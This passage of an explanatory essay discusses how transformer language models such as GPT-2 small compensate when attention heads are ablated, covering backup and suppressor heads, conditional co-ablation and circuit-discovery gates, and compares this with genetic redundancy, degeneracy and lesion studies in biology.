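| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Listed as a backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
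| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

Only four of the seven heads are among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified. The other three are 10.7, which is a suppressor, 10.0, which is one of the original name movers, and 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a backup but which is not one of the eight. Of the remaining four backups, 9.0 and 9.7 can't respond to the core because they are in the same layer, and 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response.

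For the four that did respond, the evidence favours the view that they were coupled all along, not switched on by ablation. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that ablation activates. The toy case shows how the two descriptions can be reconciled, since a head can contribute little in the intact model while the name movers suppress it.

Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are harder to classify. Moving the name movers along the axis changes which name they copy, but preserves whatever they write for both sentences of a pair. A head that responds to losing that shared part would react when the name movers are deleted but not when they are moved along the axis. This is one possible explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it.

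Which heads qualify also depends on details of the method. When Ahmad and colleagues chose the replacement values as they had in the true/false experiments, all ten heads qualified, though the lines predicted the half doses less well. When they left the intact run out of the original fits, two of the later heads no longer qualified, but head 8.10 qualified even though it runs before the core and can't respond to it.

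One result supports McDougall and colleagues' finding, from the weights, that name movers influence later heads by changing where those later heads attend. Across the ten heads, the size of the gain correlated at 0.82 with how well the core's output lined up with the weights that form each head's queries. The correlations for the weights that form keys and values were both about −0.25.

Head 11.10 failed the test because its response fell and then rose as the dose changed, but the response became nearly linear when the researchers moved head 10.7 together with the name movers. A part with a simple coupling can therefore look irregular when another part that responds to the same signal is between it and the core.

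### Standing opposition in intact models

If suppressors are always active, their effect in the intact model limits how much they can compensate. A suppressor that subtracts 0.4 logits can restore at most 0.4, unless it starts to support the answer. Gupta and colleagues measured this limit on the name task in GPT-2 XL. The copy-suppression heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, and ablating ten name-retrieving heads removed 0.32 of that suppression.

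That is only a third of what the model recovered, and other components supplied about half. So release of suppression by these heads can't explain all the compensation, though a standing coupling might. Like the toy counterweight, the other components may have their own evidence, which an earlier part normally holds back. These figures describe only the end points of an ablation, so they don't show whether those components respond in proportion.

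Suppression in the intact model also helps explain why larger models recover less. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the suppressors subtracted about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final score. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the suppressors subtracted less, which offset about 73% of the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the suppressors subtracted only 0.2 logits to begin with, and their release offset little more than 10% of the loss.

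Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models need more suppression because they overshoot. In the four smaller models, predictions read off partway through the network favoured the right name more strongly than the final predictions did. This never happened in the two largest models. During training, suppression broadly grew and shrank along with the overshoot. This is consistent with suppression developing to correct the overshoot, but the researchers did not manipulate either one to test this.

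Opposition also occurs on a larger scale, between neighbouring layers. In intact models from five of seven families, Patrawala and colleagues found that the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. By comparison, unrelated vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. When the outputs were taken from different tokens, to control for each layer's typical output, the similarity was usually within about 0.03 of zero.

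The average also combines two kinds of interaction. Across tokens and layers, most of the similarities clustered near −0.2, with a smaller cluster near +0.1. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the network and came mostly from MLPs. Opposition was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, and on tokens with more text before them.

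When the researchers varied a layer's output in steps of a tenth, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with it. As in the graded test on the core neurons, there was no sign of a threshold. This measure is less informative, though, because cosine similarity captures the direction of the response but not its size.

When that output is removed, the next layer tends to write in the missing direction. If the two behaviours have the same cause, the layer would be what the toy case calls a counterweight with a positive own term.

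The next layer opposes only some of what the previous one writes. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how it would respond to small changes in different directions. Along the directions most prominent in the previous layer's output, the next layer either cancelled the change, subtracting about as much as it had added, or increased it by about half. For neighbouring layers that didn't oppose each other, most responses were close to zero.

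They suggest that one layer proposes several possible interpretations and the next rejects those that don't fit. In the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last three digits, and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea directly. If it is right, this correction is useful in every run, and compensation after an ablation would be a by-product.

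In OLMo 7B, this opposition spread to more layers as pretraining continued. It also developed during pretraining in two sizes of OLMo 2. Like the counterweights in the base models, it was present before any training to follow instructions.

GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern of opposition between neighbouring layers, yet it has the best-known backup heads and a very strong counterweight in head 10.7. Correction between adjacent layers therefore can't be the general cause of backup heads. The measurements also differ in scale. Each layer of GPT-2 small combines the outputs of 12 heads and an MLP, so two heads can be strongly coupled without their layers opposing each other overall.

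## Finding silent backups by removing parts together

A graded test can show how a later part responds, but only if researchers already suspect that part. A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model may be hard to suspect, because ablating it alone leaves the score unchanged, just as ablating an irrelevant part would. Its importance appears only when researchers ablate it together with the part it backs up and find more damage than the two separate ablations would predict.

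### Interaction in three small systems

Let $D(A)$ be the damage from ablating part A, meaning the intact score minus the score without A. The interaction between two parts is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages:

$$I_{AB} = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

If each part makes the same contribution whether or not the other is present, the interaction is zero. Three small systems show what other values can mean. An OR system scores 1 if at least one of its two parts works, while an AND system scores 1 only if both work. In the third system, one part, the writer, adds 1 to the score, and the other, the suppressor, subtracts 0.7 in response.

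| System | Intact score | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Writer (A) and suppressor (B) | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 |

Removing the suppressor alone raises the score from 0.3 to 1, a damage of −0.7. If the writer is already gone, removing the suppressor changes nothing. The separate damages sum to −0.4 while the joint damage is 0.3, so the interaction is +0.7.

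A positive interaction is therefore not enough to show that a network has a spare copy. Either part of the OR system can do the whole job, but the suppressor can't do any of the writer's job. We can tell these cases apart by measuring B's effect before and after removing A. This effect grows from 0 to 1 in the OR system, but shrinks from 0.7 to 0 when B is the suppressor.

An interaction also doesn't show that either part changed its behaviour. Both parts of an OR system may be active all the time, while a later part needs only one of them. Removing A then leaves B's output unchanged. This is relevant to backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 in GPT-2 small, which can't respond to the name movers but can still matter more without them.

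### OR gates in circuit discovery

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same logic to explain why automated circuit searches miss backups. These searches treat a model as a graph and look for the connections that matter to a task. Most run the model on the original text, replace the signal on a connection with the one from an altered text, and keep the connection if the output changes.

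In an OR gate, replacing one input changes nothing. A search that discards connections one at a time will drop the first input it tests and keep the second, which is now essential, so the order of testing determines which input it recovers. A search that estimates each connection's effect from gradients can miss both inputs.

Running the search in reverse solves this problem. The researcher starts from the altered text and restores the original signals one at a time. Restoring either input of an OR gate restores the output, so this search finds both. But it can miss the inputs of an AND gate, because restoring one has no effect while the other is missing. Both searches can find inputs whose effects add up, an arrangement Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate.

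They therefore run both searches and label a connection AND if only the usual search finds it, OR if only the reverse search does, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches are about equally strict. If one keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled AND or OR. To limit this, they make both searches return the same number of connections.

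When they applied the method to GPT-2 small on the name task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. We would expect this if the OR gates represent redundancy. However, the ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than either the OR or AND gates, so most of the circuit's behavior on this task may not depend on all-or-nothing combinations.

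Chen and colleagues found that removing the circuit identified by the combined searches reduced the model's performance more than removing a circuit of the same size from the usual search, which left some of the alternative routes in place. Combining the searches didn't make the circuit better at reproducing the model's normal output.

### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues narrow the search by asking which heads become important after a group of heads is removed. The researcher chooses that group, called the primary set $S$, and the method ranks all the other heads.

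For each candidate head $u$, the method measures the effect of ablating $u$ twice, once with the primary set present and once with it removed. If $z_0$ is the intact model's list of logits and $z_M$ is the list after ablating the heads in $M$, the two effects are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}.$$

The conditional co-ablation score is the growth in the size of the effect:

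$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures how unevenly the ablation changes the logits. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. It is zero if the ablation adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researcher can compute it without specifying the right answer.

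Because $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of an effect and ignores its sign, the score distinguishes cases that look the same under the interaction. It is positive for a part of the OR system, whose effect grows, and negative for the suppressor, whose effect shrinks. But a head whose effect grows in a harmful direction also gets a high score, so a high-scoring head still needs testing.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual parts in the intact model can be insufficient to find a backup. Their proof constructs a model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant part $n$. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, let $a_b$ be the backup's activation, and let $w$ be the change in logits that the primary set normally supplies. The model's logits are

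$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w.$$

When the primary set is present, the bracket equals 1 regardless of the backup's activation, so ablating the backup or slightly adjusting its activation changes nothing. The same is true of $n$, which has no connection to the output. If the backup and $n$ have the same activation, any score based on a single part's activation, gradient or ablation effect will be the same for both. Once the primary set is removed, the bracket equals $a_b$, so the backup supplies the whole contribution while $n$ still does nothing.

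This shows that a perfectly silent backup is possible, but not that real models contain one. The proof also covers only information about one part at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding a backup in the intact model by looking at how parts behave together.

A further result shows what the comparison between the two ablations measures. If $I_{us}$ is the interaction between the candidate and one member of the primary set, and $I_{uss'}$ is the extra effect of removing three heads that no smaller group explains, then

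$$\delta z_{u|S} = \delta z_u + \sum_{s} I_{us} + \sum_{s,s'} I_{uss'} + \dots$$

The sums continue up to the interaction between the candidate and the whole primary set. The equation is exact because subtracting the effect of removing $S$ alone cancels every term that doesn't involve the candidate. With three name movers in the primary set, each candidate has seven interaction terms: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. The method gives their total without measuring each one, though terms with opposite signs can cancel out.

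### Recovering the known backups

The name task provides a test because Wang and colleagues had already identified eight backups by knocking out the name movers. Gong and colleagues first compared the damage from removing heads one at a time with that from removing them together. With no heads removed, the score was 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
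| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up. The excess comes from interactions between the groups, because within each group the joint damage was slightly below the sum. With all eleven heads removed, the model still kept about half of its original score, so other components must also support the right answer.

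When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the score fell by 0.28 logits, or 11%, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a 5% loss for the same heads. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and replaced each head's output with an average, while Gong and colleagues used one main template and replaced the outputs with zeros.

The choice of prompts and the choice of replacement values can both change such a small loss considerably. When Erramilli replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, the score fell by 0.46 logits on one template and by 0.30 on average across eight sentence forms. With zeros, judging from the published figures, the score rose by about 0.11 on average. The gap between 5% and 11% therefore doesn't show that the experiments' results conflict about the backups, but it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the prompts and how much from the zeros.

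Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 other heads. They report accuracy as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best standard measure of each head's importance in the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring the heads only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement over the standard measure came from comparing the heads before and after the removal.

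The ranking is less precise than one might expect from 0.941, because only eight of the 141 heads are known backups. Four of them were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cut-off excluded.

The backups' high ranking depended on removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the score and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. It was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers as the primary set, but fell to 0.74 when four unrelated heads were added to all three.

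The backups can also be detected in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attended to the right name gave 0.96, though this requires knowing what the heads are supposed to do. The real backups are therefore far from silent, unlike the part in the proof. Standard importance scores measure the effect of one head at a time, so they miss the backups.

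### What the selected heads do

With the name movers removed, freezing the eight known backups at their intact outputs had lowered the score by a further 0.57 logits. Gong and colleagues did the same with the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, and the score fell by 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. So the selected heads' response to losing the name movers helps the model.

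But a large loss from freezing heads doesn't show that they are backups. The top eight heads by a standard gradient-based score included none of the known backups, yet freezing them caused a loss of 1.36 logits. Freezing can also stop a suppressor from weakening when the name movers are removed. The suppressor then keeps lowering the answer's score as much as it did in the intact model, so the score falls even though the suppressor never did the name movers' job.

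Gong and colleagues therefore tested whether the selected heads could stand in for the known backups. They removed the name movers along with either the selected heads or the known backups, and compared the resulting scores prompt by prompt. The scores differed by 0.99 logits on average, compared with 1.24 when they used random heads instead of the selected ones. The improvement was modest, although the predicted probabilities matched more closely.

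The selected heads did better at completing the circuit. A circuit without the backups differed from the full model by 0.47 logits in its response to losing the name movers. Adding the eight selected heads reduced this difference to 0.24, slightly below the 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding random heads didn't help.

The method was less informative for other kinds of head. Gong and colleagues removed heads with different roles and froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The ranking by conditional co-ablation agreed with the ranking by repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. For duplicate-token heads it was 0.03. This may be partly because some of these heads receive little repair.

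They also tried the method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B. These models have no documented backups, so the researchers used induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They removed the four heads with the strongest induction behaviour and ten more chosen by conditional co-ablation. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

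These results show that the method finds important heads in many models, but not that those heads were silent. Averaged over model families, removing the heads it chose did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones, and removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score computed on the intact model did 6.9 times as much. If the important heads had been silent, that score should have missed many of them.

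### When separate effects are enough

In GPT-2 small, the name movers interact more strongly with their suppressors than with their backups. On the template where removing the name movers lowered the score by 0.46 logits, Erramilli found that removing the backups alone lowered it by 0.35. If the effects were independent, removing both groups would have lowered the score by 0.81, but it fell by 1.87, an interaction of about +1.06.

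The interaction between the name movers and the two negative heads averaged +1.83 across eight sentence forms. It was larger than the interaction between the name movers and the backups in every form, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros or averages. The name movers and negative heads are an example of the writer and suppressor system in a real model. A search that ranked groups by interaction alone would put the negative heads ahead of the backups.

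Erramilli also tested how much interactions between groups of heads matter for predicting the effect of an ablation. He removed 239 sets of heads, fitted formulas to some of the results, and used them to predict the rest. A formula in which each group had its own effect, regardless of the others, explained 75% of the variance. Adding an interaction between the name movers and the negative heads raised this to 89%, while adding one between the name movers and the backups raised it only to 77%.

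The backup interaction improves the predictions only slightly, partly because it is strongest when both groups are completely removed, and few of the 239 sets came close to removing both. A backup can therefore be vital after one particular failure and still hardly affect the average prediction. A formula that predicts most ablations well may also fail badly on the combination that removes a function entirely.

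In another experiment, Erramilli pushed the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B along directions that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, at eight different layers, and measured how much more likely the model became to begin its answer with a refusal. Adding up the layers' separate effects explained 98.3% of the variance on combinations of pushes that hadn't been used for fitting. Including all 28 pairwise interactions gave no detectable improvement.

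The layers of Qwen2.5-7B might still compensate for one another if one were removed, because the experiment only added limited pushes along chosen directions and didn't remove any component. Erramilli shows mathematically that the part of a response not accounted for by the sum of the separate effects may grow with the size of the intervention. A model could therefore respond additively to small pushes and still have strong interactions after a deletion.

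Whether effects add up also depends on how researchers divide the system into parts. Erramilli demonstrates this with Tracr, a tool that converts simple programs into working transformers. One program detects the letter A followed by B. If the list of parts includes the finished detector, its effect alone predicts the output perfectly. If the list has only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", their separate effects explain about half of the variance in the same program's output, and adding their product explains the rest.

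### Silent backups with a fixed gain

The toy counterweight in the graded test contributed nothing in the intact model but had a fixed gain. A silent backup is therefore compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' claim that compensating parts are coupled all along. The gain is also closely related to the interaction.

Suppose an earlier part adds $w$ to the score directly and also sends a signal to a later part. The later part contributes $\text{own}$ without the signal and $\text{own} + \gamma$ with it, where $\gamma$ is the gain. The intact score is $w + \text{own} + \gamma$. Removing the earlier part costs $w + \gamma$, removing the later part costs $\text{own} + \gamma$, and removing both costs the whole score. The interaction is therefore

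$$I = (w + \text{own} + \gamma) - (w + \gamma) - (\text{own} + \gamma) = -\gamma.$$

In this simple case, the interaction is the gain with its sign reversed. The suppressor has a gain of −0.7 and an own of 0, so its interaction is +0.7. The toy counterweight has a gain of −1 and an own of 1, so its interaction is +1 even though ablating it alone has no effect. The interaction doesn't depend on own, so we can't use it to tell a backup from a suppressor.

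Even the perfectly silent backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues has a fixed gain. Its contribution is $(1-q)\,a_b w$, which rises steadily as $q$ falls from 1 to 0. If half of the primary signal remains, the backup supplies half of its full contribution. The proof therefore doesn't require a backup that is silent in the intact model to switch on abruptly.

Their measurements on the real backups also look more like a steady response than a switch. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured the average damage from then ablating one of the eight backups:

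| Name movers' output removed | Damage from ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| None | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The damage rises by almost the same amount at each step, as expected with a fixed gain. As in the graded test, averages could hide abrupt changes in individual cases, but the backups as a group are unlikely to start compensating only once the name movers fail completely.

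Head 10.6 is one of the two backups that didn't measurably respond when Ahmad and colleagues changed which name the name movers copied. But when Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, the head's direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits. The head may therefore respond mainly to the part of the name movers' output that doesn't depend on which name they copy. Reducing that output in steps and recording head 10.6 separately would show whether it too responds in proportion to the reduction.

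## How biologists tell spare copies from distributed robustness

Biologists observed compensation long before anyone ablated an attention head. They usually study a gene by disabling it and seeing what goes wrong, but often nothing does. Researchers can delete about 80% of the genes in baker's yeast, one at a time, without affecting survival or growth in several environments, according to *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks*. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell has used such results to argue against treating genes as modular causes. Biologists have mostly asked the narrower question of whether the cell has a spare copy of the lost gene or compensates in some other way.

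### Spare genes or a flexible network

In *Distributed robustness versus redundancy as causes of mutational robustness* (2005), the biologist Andreas Wagner compares two explanations for how organisms withstand mutations. The first is redundancy. Errors in copying DNA sometimes leave an organism with two copies of a gene, and if one fails, the other can do its job. The second is distributed robustness, in which many different parts contribute to a function and the system keeps working after losing one of them, even though it has no copy of that part.

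Metabolism provides an example of this second kind. The bacterium *E. coli* needs a molecule called NADPH to build other molecules, and it makes much of its supply through a pathway that starts with one enzyme. Without that enzyme, the bacterium still grows nearly as well, because it makes more NADPH through reactions that normally have other jobs too. In a 2000 simulation of the bacterium's central metabolism, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson predicted that only seven gene products were essential for growth on glucose with oxygen, and 15 without oxygen.

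The two explanations make different predictions about duplicate genes. If spare copies cause most of the robustness, deleting a gene should do less harm the more closely its duplicate resembles it. Wagner looked for this pattern in the yeast data available in 2000, did not find it, and concluded that interactions among unrelated genes were the main cause of robustness.

Better data soon complicated this. Zhenglong Gu and colleagues examined nearly all the yeast strains with a single gene deleted. Weitzman's *Generating robustness* (2003) reports that deleting a gene was less often lethal when it had a duplicate. Compensation was also more common when the two copies were more alike, the pattern Wagner had looked for. Gu and colleagues estimated that duplicates explain at least a quarter of the deletions with no visible effect.

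Wagner was more cautious in 2005 than in 2000, judging distributed robustness "equally or more important" than redundancy. He cited large-scale deletion studies and the tendency of duplicate genes to diverge in function. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008) weakened the second point in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, which found that many duplicates still overlap heavily in function even after very long periods of evolution. *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* (2012) describes the greater importance of distributed robustness in yeast as disputed.

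The dispute is hard to settle partly because there is a third explanation for a harmless deletion, that the gene does nothing under the experimental conditions. *Plasticity of genetic interactions in metabolic networks of yeast* (Harrison, Papp and colleagues, 2007) separates this explanation from compensation and notes that both may apply to the same gene. When researchers exposed yeast to many chemicals and stresses, they found that nearly every gene was needed for the best growth in at least one condition. If deleting a gene without a duplicate looks harmless under standard laboratory conditions, that is therefore weak evidence for distributed robustness unless researchers have also tested the deletion under other conditions.

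### Parts that overlap without being copies

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Degeneracy is easy to confuse with redundancy, but degenerate parts that do the same thing in one situation may do different things in another, whereas identical copies do the same thing in every situation.

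Their examples include the genetic code, in which several three-letter sequences can stand for the same amino acid. UUA and CUU both stand for leucine, so a cell builds the same protein from either. But they are not equally vulnerable to mutation, because changing one letter of UUA can produce UAA, which makes the cell stop building the protein, and no single change to CUU can do that.

The immune system is another example. Antibodies with different structures can bind to the same target, so losing one kind need not leave the body defenceless. Antibodies that share one target may differ in what else they bind, and this variety lets the immune system respond to new targets.

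Duplicate genes can pass from one category to the other. They start out identical and become degenerate as they diverge, so the boundary is a matter of degree. The terms are not settled either. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (2022), which belongs to a line of work on measuring degeneracy formally, lists "distributed robustness" as another name for it. It is useful to keep the two apart, because a degenerate part can do the lost part's job, while distributed robustness needs no such part:

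| | What preserves the function | What happens if the main substitute goes too | The substitute in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A copy of the lost part | The function fails | Behaves as the lost part would |
| Degeneracy | A different part that can do the same job | The function fails, unless there are further substitutes | Sometimes behaves differently |
| Distributed robustness | Adjustments in many parts with other jobs | Usually only some of the function goes | Has its own job |

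Even with these definitions, the answer can depend on how finely we divide the system. In *E. coli*, no single enzyme replaces the missing one, which looks like distributed robustness. But if we count whole pathways as the parts, one route to NADPH has taken over from another, which looks like degeneracy.

### A gene that zebrafish mutants can do without

Counting the harmless deletions in a genome does not show why any one of them is harmless. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, investigated one case in zebrafish. They disabled *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels, in two ways. A knockout mutation damaged the gene itself. A knockdown left the gene intact but stopped cells from making protein from its messenger RNA (mRNA), the gene's working copy.

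The knockdown cut the protein by about 80%, and the embryos developed severe defects in their blood vessels. The mutants made little or none of the normal protein, yet they grew into fertile adults, and fewer than 5% of them had any brain haemorrhage.

Rossi and colleagues tested whether the knockdown molecule was toxic by injecting it into the offspring of parents that each carried one mutated copy of the gene. About a quarter of these embryos had no working copy. A toxic molecule should have harmed these mutants as often as their siblings. At the lower of two doses, one of the 42 embryos with vessel defects was a mutant, compared with eight of the ten that looked normal. The molecule rarely harmed the mutants because they had almost nothing for it to block.

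This control matters because knockout and knockdown can give different results for reasons other than compensation. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024) applies the same test to a fruit-fly gene and suggests that side effects of the knockdown may explain the mismatch.

Rossi and colleagues then compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal zebrafish. Only Emilin3a, which shares a functional region with Egfl7, differed significantly. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, but it did not rise significantly after the knockdown. When the researchers injected mRNA for Emilins into knocked-down embryos, many of the embryos did not develop the defects. Emilins can therefore compensate for the loss of Egfl7. To show how far the mutants depend on Emilins, one would have to remove them as well as Egfl7, much as Gong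 and colleagues held the backup heads at their intact outputs.

*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) found that mutant cells made related genes more active because they were destroying the faulty mRNA, not because they detected a missing protein. Supplying the mutants with normal mRNA for the lost gene left the related genes just as active. Blocking the destruction of the faulty mRNA reduced or abolished the response, and injecting fast-decaying mRNA into healthy embryos produced it even though no protein was missing.

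Mutants that produced no mRNA from the damaged gene mostly failed to compensate and were worse off. Zebrafish missing the whole *egfl7* gene had pronounced blood vessel defects, unlike those with the small mutation. So the more complete deletion did more harm partly because it also removed the signal for compensation.

This process, transcriptional adaptation, selects substitutes by their resemblance to the lost gene. In three kinds of mutant mouse cell, at least half of the genes with a similar sequence became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) identifies a protein, ILF3, that connects the destroyed mRNA to the genes that respond. Without ILF3, the faulty mRNA decayed as fast as before but the response weakened, so ILF3 must act after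 the decay. The exact trigger of the response is still debated, according to *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025).

Other cases fit the simpler idea that losing the protein is what matters. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) describes mice that lack the gene *Rpl22* but still make proteins normally, because a related gene that the RPL22 protein usually represses becomes more active. This is much like the toy counterweight in the graded test, because the substitute was coupled to the lost part all along and can also do its job. Such coupling may be common even among true duplicates, since *Genetic Redundancy* (Kafri, Springer and Pilpel, 2009) proposes that feedback between redundant copies is useful in itself. So two copies don't necessarily work independently.

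The zebrafish experiments are a warning to anyone who ablates components, because the result depended on how the gene was disabled. One method left the fish healthy, and the other two made them unhealthy in different ways. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, insist that any claim of robustness should specify the disturbance. Claims about ablation should likewise specify whether it was zero, mean or resample ablation. In the zebrafish, the trigger for compensation is also largely separate from the lost function, as it is for most of GPT-2 small's backup heads.

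### What one lesion can show, and what needs two

Neuroscientists have two main ways to find which brain regions a task depends on. They can scan healthy people during the task and see which regions are active, or they can study patients with brain damage and see who fails the task. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, point out that neither method alone will reveal degenerate systems.

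For example, *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (2021) explains that a reader can pronounce a regularly spelled word either by recognising it whole or by converting its letters to sounds. A scan of a healthy reader may show both systems at work, but it can't show that either would be enough on its own. A patient who has lost one system may still read the word perfectly, which would wrongly suggest that the damaged region has nothing to do with reading.

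A patient who has lost both reading systems won't be able to read. As with the OR and AND systems, this alone doesn't show that either system would be enough. We also need patients who have lost only one or the other and can still read.

Price and Friston therefore propose alternating between the methods. Researchers would scan patients who still perform a task well despite brain damage to see which regions they now use, then check whether patients who also have damage to those regions can still do the task. Conditional co-ablation follows similar logic, but Gong and colleagues can choose which heads to remove, whereas neuroscientists have to work with whatever damage strokes and injuries cause.

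Under degeneracy, several systems can each do the same task, so there may be no one brain region that is both necessary and sufficient for it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) recounts that researchers had hoped to identify such a region by combining lesions and scans.

The two reading systems give different results on other words. Converting letters to sounds gives the wrong pronunciation for "yacht", and recognising whole words doesn't help with an invented word such as "blick". A patient may therefore read regular words well despite a loss in one system, which a list of irregular and invented words would reveal.

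### Applying the tests to transformers

Joint removal can be applied directly to transformers as well as genes. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mice that lack two of the three *Cyclin D* genes and have defects only in tissues that fail to increase the activity of the third. In transformers, the name movers interact strongly with their suppressors as well as their backups, so joint removal alone can't identify a spare copy.

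Biologists can also compare the sequences of genes that substitute for each other to see how similar they are, because duplicates descend from a common ancestor. Attention heads have no common ancestor, and all the heads in GPT-2 small share one design, so they can differ only in their weights and the resulting behavior. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble the name movers in what they attend to and copy.

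The yeast and reading examples suggest also testing the substitutes in other conditions. Rushing and Nanda did some of this when they found backup heads moving names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. A fuller test would remove a name mover and a backup separately across many kinds of text and compare which predictions get worse. If the same predictions always got worse, the heads would be redundant, but the known differences among the backups make degeneracy more likely.

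The neurons that compensate for head 10.11 in Pythia-160M look more like distributed robustness, since different neurons respond on different tokens. However, most of the neurons that compensated most strongly were suppressors that had less to suppress after the ablation. All three biological categories describe ways a function survives, so reduced suppression doesn't fit any of them when nothing replaces the head's lost contribution.

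The comparison with biology is weakest in timing. After an ablation, a transformer's weights stay the same and its later layers respond within a single pass, whereas cells and brains can keep adapting. Yeast sometimes acquires new mutations that compensate for a deleted gene. Mice that lack *Pkm2* from conception are viable and fertile, but cultured cells stopped dividing when researchers deleted the gene later. El-Brolosy and Stainier suggest that animals may build up compensation as they develop, though they add that influences from other cells could explain some such differences.

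Brains can recover by relearning or by switching to another system. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* associates switching with severe damage and relearning with partial damage, after which the damaged system can regain some of its capacity. An ablated transformer can only switch unless someone trains it further, which makes its compensation easier to interpret in one respect. If GPT-2 small still outputs "Mary" without its name movers, the ability to do so was already in its weights. When a patient reads well a year after a stroke, however, we can't tell from the reading alone whether the second system could already read before the stroke.

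Transcriptional adaptation is closer to the transformer case than relearning is. When *egfl7* fails in zebrafish, the cell uses its *emilin* genes more without changing their sequence, much as a fixed set of weights gives different activations on a different input. But genes can influence one another in both directions throughout the cell's life, whereas in a transformer's single pass only later layers can respond to earlier ones.

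## Whether compensation counts against modularity

Mitchell's argument against modular genes starts from the same kind of result as self-repair. When researchers disable one part, other parts seem to behave differently. Whether a similar argument works for transformers depends on what "modular" means. People use the word for at least four claims, and some of them can be true of a network when others are false.

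### Four meanings of "modular"

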